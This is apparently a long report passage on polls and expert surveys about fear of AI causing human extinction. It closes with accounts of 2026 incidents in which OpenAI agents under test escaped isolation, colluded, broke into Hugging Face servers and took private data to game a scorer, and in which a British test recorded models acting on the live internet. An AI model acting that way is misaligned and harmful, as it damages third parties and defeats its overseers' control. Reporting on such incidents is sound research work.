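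YouGov has asked Americans about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race" since spring 2023. In its first large survey, of 20,810 adults, 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives a total of 43 per cent that November. According to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, the total had fallen to 36 per cent by late 2024. YouGov recorded a rise between March and June 2025, and the total reached 45 per cent in spring 2026.

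Concern about extinction was therefore about as common in spring 2026 as three years earlier, and YouGov's polls show no steady rise in between, even though AI had become far more capable. The first result may have been unusually high, because YouGov first asked the question within days of the open letter calling for a pause in AI training.

Worry about AI in general has climbed. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and was still about half in 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports from Pew's June 2026 survey that young adults' concern has kept climbing and that worry about job losses is rising too. Before September 2026, then, Americans had grown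 warier of AI without becoming more worried that it would kill everyone, a pattern that films about killer machines explain poorly.

### September 2026

Politico's poll began four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and one day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

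The Express Tribune reports that about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 per cent thought the leaders were trying to make their products look powerful or important.

CBS News and YouGov interviewed about 2,000 adults that same week. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, although pessimism about AI existed alongside optimism about scientific advances. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

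Polls that repeated questions from before September give a mixed picture of how opinion changed that month. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, but a three-point difference between samples of that size could easily be due to chance.

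The clearest change was a growing gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. One possible reason is that conservatives heard Donald Trump call the alarm a hoax, while liberals distrusted him and the technology companies. But nobody has shown this, and the gap may have opened well before he spoke. Both groups have had access to the same films since 1984, so the films can't explain why only liberals became more worried after 2023.

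Whether fear of AI divides people politically depends on the question. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which breaks down the Politico results by 2024 vote, reports that 17 per cent of both Trump and Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. But 26 per cent of Harris voters called the risk significant, compared with 17 per cent of Trump voters. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decisions, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, and a statistical model of who worries explained only 8 per cent of the differences between people.

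### Other countries

Most research on public attitudes to AI comes from a few wealthy countries. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies published since 2011 and found that 28 per cent covered the United States, three times the share for any other country. They were surprised that hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that most fears of extinction are about.

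Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in early 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited. Americans and Italians were the most worried, at 50 per cent each, and South Koreans the least, at 16 per cent. South Korea is among the most technologically advanced of the 25 and has its own popular science fiction, so neither advanced technology nor science fiction seems enough to make a country afraid. However, Pew asked about AI in everyday life, so the answers are weak evidence about fear of extinction. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry during the warnings of September 2026.

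In early November 2026 the polling firm Russian Field and the popular science site Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that "more than 60 per cent" thought them justified, but its own figures add up to 59 per cent (18 per cent said definitely justified and 41 per cent said more justified than not). Another 31 per cent called the fears exaggerated. Because the question offered both views, agreement bias was less of a problem than in the Yahoo poll. But some of the 59 per cent may not be afraid, since a person can think a fear is justified without feeling it.

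Among Russians, 68 per cent of those over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the United States, an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, although it asked about the speed of AI development and not about loss of control. Anyone who claims that young people are calm because they understand AI, or frightened because they will have to live with it, would need to explain the results in both countries.

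The table lists the main polls on extinction and loss of control. All of them surveyed Americans except the last.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Wording, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | 2015 | Adults | Worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% |
| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | 2,000 adults | Expected effect of high-level machine intelligence | 12% "extremely bad", possibly extinction |
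| Monmouth | January 2023 | Adults | Same as in 2015 | 55% |
| YouGov | Spring 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov | November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% |
| YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% |
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,128 adults | Pick up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% picked AI |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
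| YouGov | Mar–Apr 2026 | 1,099 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that AI will cause extinction | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026 | Adults | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
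| Russian Field | November 3–6, 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Fears of AI escaping control are justified | 59% |

### Whether the fears resemble the films

The threat to human survival behind Quinnipiac's 73 per cent could come from people who use AI as a weapon, as well as from an AI that acts on its own, like Skynet. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent said AI agents acting on their own. CBS and YouGov found the same order two weeks earlier. Most people worried about models acting alone, and even more worried about people using them to do harm.

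A third of the public is still a large group. Its main fear resembles both the plot of *The Terminator* and what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face that July, so we can't tell from the resemblance where the fear came from.

Other dangers frighten people more than extinction. In its spring 2026 survey YouGov showed each person ten harms drawn at random from a list of 15, and later asked everyone about the end of the human race. The share who were "very concerned" was:

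- 63 per cent for deepfakes
- 57 per cent for a decline of human oversight in decision-making
- 56 per cent for political propaganda
- 54 per cent for the loss of privacy
- 45 per cent for the replacement of human jobs
- 44 per cent for the creation of harmful weapons
- 37 per cent for the reinforcement of social biases, the lowest of the 15
- 18 per cent for the end of the human race

Twice as many people were very concerned about bias as about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found the same order in their experiments. The high figure for human oversight is more surprising. People may dislike the idea of a computer rejecting their mortgage application or insurance claim with nobody to appeal to. The films rarely show this kind of loss of control to machines.

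Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how much they fear various things. In its spring 2026 survey, AI harming the political process ranked third, after corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* adds that AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships were in the top 25, and that AI harming the environment ranked just behind high medical bills. None of these fears is about machines setting out to kill people. The closest film Marketplace's correspondent could think of was *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system.

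People raise similar concerns when they talk freely about AI. When YouGov interviewed British residents in 2026, 32 per cent mentioned its misuse for fraud, scams, deepfakes and other crimes. Open answers are useful because the pollster hasn't suggested anything. Hardly anyone named *The Terminator* in reply to the open question that Brewer and colleagues analysed.

"Scary Robots", a 2019 paper by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, is the best evidence that people respond to film-like ideas. They surveyed a representative sample of about 1,000 British adults. Asked what AI was, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition and 25 per cent said it meant robots. The survey also presented four hopeful stories about AI and four frightening ones, including an uprising of the machines. Only two of the eight caused more excitement than concern, the hopes that AI would make life easier and that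 it would extend life. The other two hopeful stories, about AI satisfying people's desires and about AI giving a country military power, mostly made people uneasy.

The researchers chose these stories because they are common in fiction and other writing about AI, so their survey inevitably recorded reactions to familiar plots. It can't show how many people would have thought of an uprising without being told about one. It also predates ChatGPT, which gave the public an AI without a body. The British public's unease also went beyond robots. Many people felt they had no influence over how AI developed, either because they thought companies and governments had too much power or because they thought nobody could stop technology.

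Science fiction has evidently not made people worry about everything it dramatizes. Films such as *Blade Runner* and *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* portray suffering machines sympathetically, but of the 16 concerns in Clearer Thinking's survey, the suffering of AI systems worried people least, by a clear margin.

The poll by the Associated Press and NORC includes an interview with Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who brought up "a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody" and said people relate to it. But his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. He used the film to talk about a future he felt he couldn't control, but his fear came from his own work. One driver can't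 represent the public, but his answers show why a reference to *The Terminator* is weak evidence of what someone fears.

### Whether the answers are shallow

A sceptic could accept these numbers and still doubt that people mean what they tell pollsters. If 17 per cent of American adults really thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, one might expect tens of millions of people to be preoccupied with it. But The Argument found that only 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, although 27 per cent had called extinction likely.

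In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described people who gave different answers to the same question in successive interviews, almost at random. He concluded that many had no real opinion and answered to be polite to the interviewer. The contradictory answers in the Yahoo poll suggest that some answers about AI don't reflect real opinions either.

Researchers can measure how many people have a steady opinion of AI by asking the same people twice and comparing their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a survey in June and July 2026 that would allow this comparison, because it included 1,241 of the 1,330 people from the center's February and March survey. A national total can't show how many opinions are steady, because it can stay the same while people change their minds in opposite directions.

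Many people who report fear of AI also use it. In YouGov's spring survey, 65 per cent of Americans used AI tools at least occasionally and 45 per cent were concerned about extinction, so at least 10 per cent, and probably many more, were in both groups. Almost half trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information. Critics sometimes treat this combination as hypocrisy, or as evidence that the fear isn't serious.

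Using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone doesn't sincerely fear AI, just as driving to work is weak evidence that someone doesn't sincerely worry about climate change. Asking a chatbot for a recipe does not noticeably add to the risk of extinction. A user can also think today's chatbots are harmless but worry about their successors, as Evan Hubinger and Coxon do, and can use the product without approving of how companies develop it.

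People who sincerely fear AI may still have good reasons to rank it low among political issues. Politico's question gave no time frame, and someone who expects disaster in 200 years may sensibly care more about this year's rent. Voters may also see little point in naming an issue on which the parties offer no clear choice. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in dealing with AI.

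An opinion that people rarely act on can become important quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI to abortion. Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion before the Supreme Court did so in 2022, but polls didn't show how much the ruling would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears it would take a crisis to make AI matter as much to voters.

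The YouGov data also show that people are more pessimistic about some things than others. About 47 per cent thought AI was already better than professionals at translating languages, but only 10 per cent thought so of judging court cases. Among people with jobs, 36 per cent were concerned that they would lose work or pay because of AI, even though 64 per cent of all Americans expected it to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Some 46 per cent expected AI to have a bad effect on society, but only 28 per cent expected it to have one on their own lives.

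That last difference may arise because people know their own circumstances well but have absorbed an exaggerated picture of everyone else's from the news. Or they may correctly see that harms such as propaganda fall on a society as a whole. Either way, people fear mostly for others or for the country, which may be one reason the fear changes so little about how they live.

### What people want done

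Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but the share who want it to stop depends on the options pollsters offer. Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. 48 per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose to continue, with about a fifth undecided. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Without the option to slow down, many who chose it would probably have chosen a pause. CBS and YouGov also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

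In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. When AP-NORC asked about the present pace instead, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said about right and 8 per cent said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said too fast.

Support for safety rules is broader. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent of Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave promoting innovation that much importance, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. When Reuters and Ipsos asked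 people to choose, 73 per cent preferred safe and responsible development to staying ahead of other countries.

These questions mostly leave out the downsides of caution. Few people will say they oppose safety, and hardly any respondents had to consider whether a pause might delay a cancer treatment. Quinnipiac did mention slower development, but many people would see that as a benefit. Support is less certain for more specific measures. YouGov asked in the spring whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, and 40 per cent were opposed, 31 per cent in favour and 30 per cent unsure. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, with software engineering and manufacturing as the exceptions.

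Many people also doubt that companies or the government will do what they want. About three-quarters of respondents told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News (2026) reports that in May 2026 two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately. A person can distrust these leaders and institutions without believing that AI will ever have goals of its own.

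The demand for regulation doesn't depend on fear of extinction either. In YouGov's spring survey, 75 per cent of Americans wanted AI to be more regulated, but only 45 per cent were concerned that it would end the human race, so at least 30 per cent wanted more regulation without reporting that concern. Even if Jensen Huang persuaded everybody that extinction by AI was science fiction, those people would still have reasons to want new rules, such as deepfakes, lost jobs or distrust of the companies.

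## Whether knowing more about AI reduces fear

If fear of AI comes from films and ignorance, it should shrink as people learn about the technology, and the researchers who build AI systems should be the least afraid. This prediction applies most clearly to the fear of an AI takeover, because a translator who learns how language models work may well worry more about her job.

The prediction rests on the *deficit model*, the assumption that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge of it, so experts can win them over by supplying the facts. Critics coined the term to describe the thinking behind a 1985 report in which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, told scientists that they had a duty to improve public understanding of their work.

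The sociologist Brian Wynne challenged the model with a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills. The government restricted sheep sales and expected to lift the restrictions within three weeks, but on some farms they lasted until 2012. Government scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which trap caesium, but the hills were acid peat, and the grass kept absorbing it. The scientists also tested a remedy on sheep in fenced plots, though farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would not thrive there. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

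Wynne concluded that the farmers' distrust did not come from a lack of knowledge. They knew things about sheep and land that the scientists had missed, and they remembered official secrecy about a 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site. Similarly, a person who doubts an AI company's assurances may be judging the company rather than the software.

The deficit model has some support. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were slightly more favourable to it. But the correlation was only about 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

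"Knowing about AI" can mean using it, understanding how it works, or knowing the arguments about its risks, and people can have one kind of knowledge without the others. A teenager may talk to a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, an engineer who trains language models may never have heard of instrumental convergence, and a philosopher who writes about that idea may be unable to program.

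### People who use AI

In April 2026 Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults about their fears. Of those who used AI at least weekly, 46 per cent were afraid or very afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. The deficit model predicts a difference in this direction.

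The nine-point gap in fear between regular users of AI and other people is modest, and nearly half of the regular users were still afraid. If each group contained about 400 people, chance alone could occasionally produce a gap that large. As Gazzetta.gr points out, the gap also doesn't show that familiarity reduces fear. People who are afraid of AI may avoid it, and regular users may differ from other people in age or education.

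*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 85 per cent of people who used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful in the October 2025 Yahoo poll, even though most Americans in the poll thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

In 2025 the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI, apparently because it seemed magical to them. Yet they also tended to find it less ethical and a little more frightening. So a survey that treats frequent users as well informed may be measuring enthusiasm rather than knowledge.

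### People who build it

The best-known comparison of expert and public views on AI is a Pew Research Center report published in April 2025. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Fifteen per cent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 per cent of the public.

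This is the strongest evidence for the prediction, but people who choose a career in AI probably liked the technology before they knew much about it, and they earn their living from it. Knowledge also doesn't explain the large gap between male and female experts. About 63 per cent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of the women. Pew found almost no gap between experts and the public on regulation, with more than half of each group worried that the government would do too little.

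*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 adults from the American public about AI that could perceive the world and feel pleasure or pain. The typical member of each group thought there was a 50 per cent chance that such a system would exist by 2050. But 41 per cent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build one, compared with 17 per cent of the researchers. And 59 per cent of the public thought such a system would be more dangerous to humanity than one without feelings, compared with 46 per cent of the researchers.

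If the public were cautious only because it expected science fiction to come true, the researchers' forecasts should have been much more sceptical than the public's. Films may still have influenced how dangerous people thought a machine with feelings would be. But people can share a forecast and still differ over whether they want it to come true, and researchers have more to lose from a ban than most of the public does.

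### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15 per cent of those invited. For one question, researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because some researchers gave very high figures.

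Some researchers saw a version of the question that covered only catastrophe through human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the overall question. But losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the overall one. This is the conjunction effect again, and AI experts are evidently subject to it too.

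AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent. The mean rose only to 18.3 per cent. Because most people answer such questions in round numbers, the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when hardly anyone has changed their mind. This can happen if the share of researchers who say 5 per cent or less falls from 51 per cent in one survey to 49 per cent in the next.

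AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power. It found that 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

The low response rate is a serious weakness. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely as their colleagues, the true share giving at least 10 per cent would be about 34 per cent instead of 51. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for such bias and found similar response rates in most of the groups they compared, but nobody can compare the worries of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

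The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it recruits participants.

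Wording affects the researchers' dates even more than their odds. In the 2024 survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, they said 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

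Other panels give different odds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. The institute later recruited a larger panel of experts to make regular forecasts about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

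Experts' estimates of AI risk also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In that study, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

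It is hard to say whether researchers fear extinction less than the public, because AI Impacts asks researchers for probabilities, while pollsters usually ask the public to choose from worded answers. In a Politico poll of six countries in September 2026, between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity (Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*). A researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent might well choose "moderate" too.

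### Hopeful, with a chance of disaster

Pew's hopeful experts and AI Impacts' worried researchers come from much the same profession, and many could have given both sets of answers without contradicting themselves. Another AI Impacts question asks researchers to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. Suppose one researcher answers like this:

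| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 25% |
| On balance good | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 15% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 10% |

She thinks a good outcome is more than three times as likely as a bad one, so she could sincerely tell Pew that she expects AI to be good for the country. But she also sees a one in ten chance of something like the end of humanity, which she should warn people about even if she is optimistic overall.

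Many AI researchers expect good outcomes but still see a chance of an extremely bad one. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48 per cent of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. The surveys also covered different periods, since Pew asked about the next 20 years and AI Impacts' general extinction question had no deadline.

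The news site Cybernews found a similar mixture in October 2026, when it surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but about 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample was small, so these percentages are only rough estimates.

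Researchers also share the public's most common worry. In the 2023 survey, 86 per cent were concerned about deepfakes, according to DailyAI.

### People who know the arguments

People who work in machine learning don't always know the arguments for worrying about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several terms from AI safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives that figure as the share who had heard of it at all.

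The experts who knew these terms were more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people overstate the catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation.

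Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they don't know the research. This reverses the deficit model, since ignorance would produce calm instead of fear. But the cause could easily run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its risks. The terms also come from a community founded largely by worried people. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, for example, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Someone who knows that phrase has probably spent time among people who share his concerns. Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name, since 51 per cent of them expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, far more than knew the technical term for the argument.

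The way Field recruited respondents may make the link look stronger than it is. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge AI safety fellowship programme where he was working. Safety researchers made up only about 9 per cent of respondents, but they knew the safety terms best and were by far the most worried. In a sample of 111, a handful of such people can create a correlation even if knowledge makes no difference to how worried everyone else is.

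Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and it was about as small after the warnings as after the neutral article. Only 87 people reached this stage, and a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a subject, so he could have missed a real effect. Still, the experiment was the only part of the study that could show cause and effect, and it didn't clearly support his explanation.

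His results do separate understanding AI from knowing the arguments about it. The most worried experts were slightly less familiar than the others with the mathematics and methods of machine learning. An engineer might say that these experts worry because they don't understand real systems. The experts might reply that an engineer can learn little about future systems from knowing how current ones work.

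Films may even make some experts more sceptical. Field thinks experts often meet a cartoon version of the worry, like *The Terminator*, before the technical one. One of his respondents described the leading misconception about catastrophic risk as AI that becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans "like many movies". Someone who thinks this is the argument for catastrophic risk will reject it and may never look for a better one.

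*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after hearing arguments about AI risk at a public talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions.

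They used the AI Impacts question but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The audience chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the average from about 51 to 57 per cent. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and only six lowered it. The change depended on how much they said they had already known about the arguments (the table leaves out one person who had known nothing):

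| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers learned the most and became more worried, the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. The drop among self-described experts comes from only two people. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to everyone else's, so in this audience knowing more had not made people more or less worried.

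These people had chosen to attend an evening event about why everyone might die, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. The study also had no control group. Newcomers may follow whichever speaker they hear, and an hour listening to Yann LeCun might have lowered the same 15 people's estimates by 12 points. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though their answers were anonymous. Soares and Kestin were studying the effect of their own event, and they acknowledge most of these limits.

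People who study both sides at length don't necessarily come to agree. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them read and argue for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160, although both now knew the same arguments.

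## Whether the conduct of AI systems supports the fear

When Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell argued about the coffee robot in 2019, neither could point to a real machine that had behaved like it. LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous. AI agents now work alone for days, and in the summer of 2026 some attacked computers and deceived people without anyone telling them to.

### What each view predicts

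If the popular image of *The Terminator* is a good guide, a dangerous AI would treat people as enemies and want to destroy or rule them, without first being given a task.

According to the technical argument, an agent with a difficult task can be expected to exceed its authority when that helps with the task, and to gather access and resources for the same reason, even if it dislikes nobody. This tendency is called instrumental convergence.

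Sceptics like LeCun and Andrew Ng predict ordinary engineering faults, such as a badly designed test or a missing safeguard, whose causes engineers should be able to find and remove.

The last two views predict many of the same incidents, because an agent that exceeds its authority always does so through some gap that an engineer could have closed. If the sceptics are right, though, incidents should become rarer as engineers learn from them, whereas the technical argument implies that more capable agents should keep finding new gaps.

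### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution.

OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

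METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed without the break-in.

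This conduct is very different from Skynet's. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes in a summary with the same title as the METR report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans (Greenblatt, 2026). Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which a machine with a survival instinct would not do. Ending a run is still consistent with instrumental convergence, because an agent has a reason to keep running only if that helps it achieve its goal.

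Other details fit the technical argument better than they fit the films. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. METR studied 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent took part. They generally recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

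Some agents called the attack unethical and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's safety training may have had some effect, but it did not stop hundreds of other agents from joining.

The evidence about the agents' aims comes mostly from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This reasoning may not fully reflect what drives the model's behaviour. METR also relied on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warns that this AI was often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential details, though METR says that no details important to the conclusions were removed without disclosure.

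### Fake identities in a British test

On July 28, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem in its own work. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 must have taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

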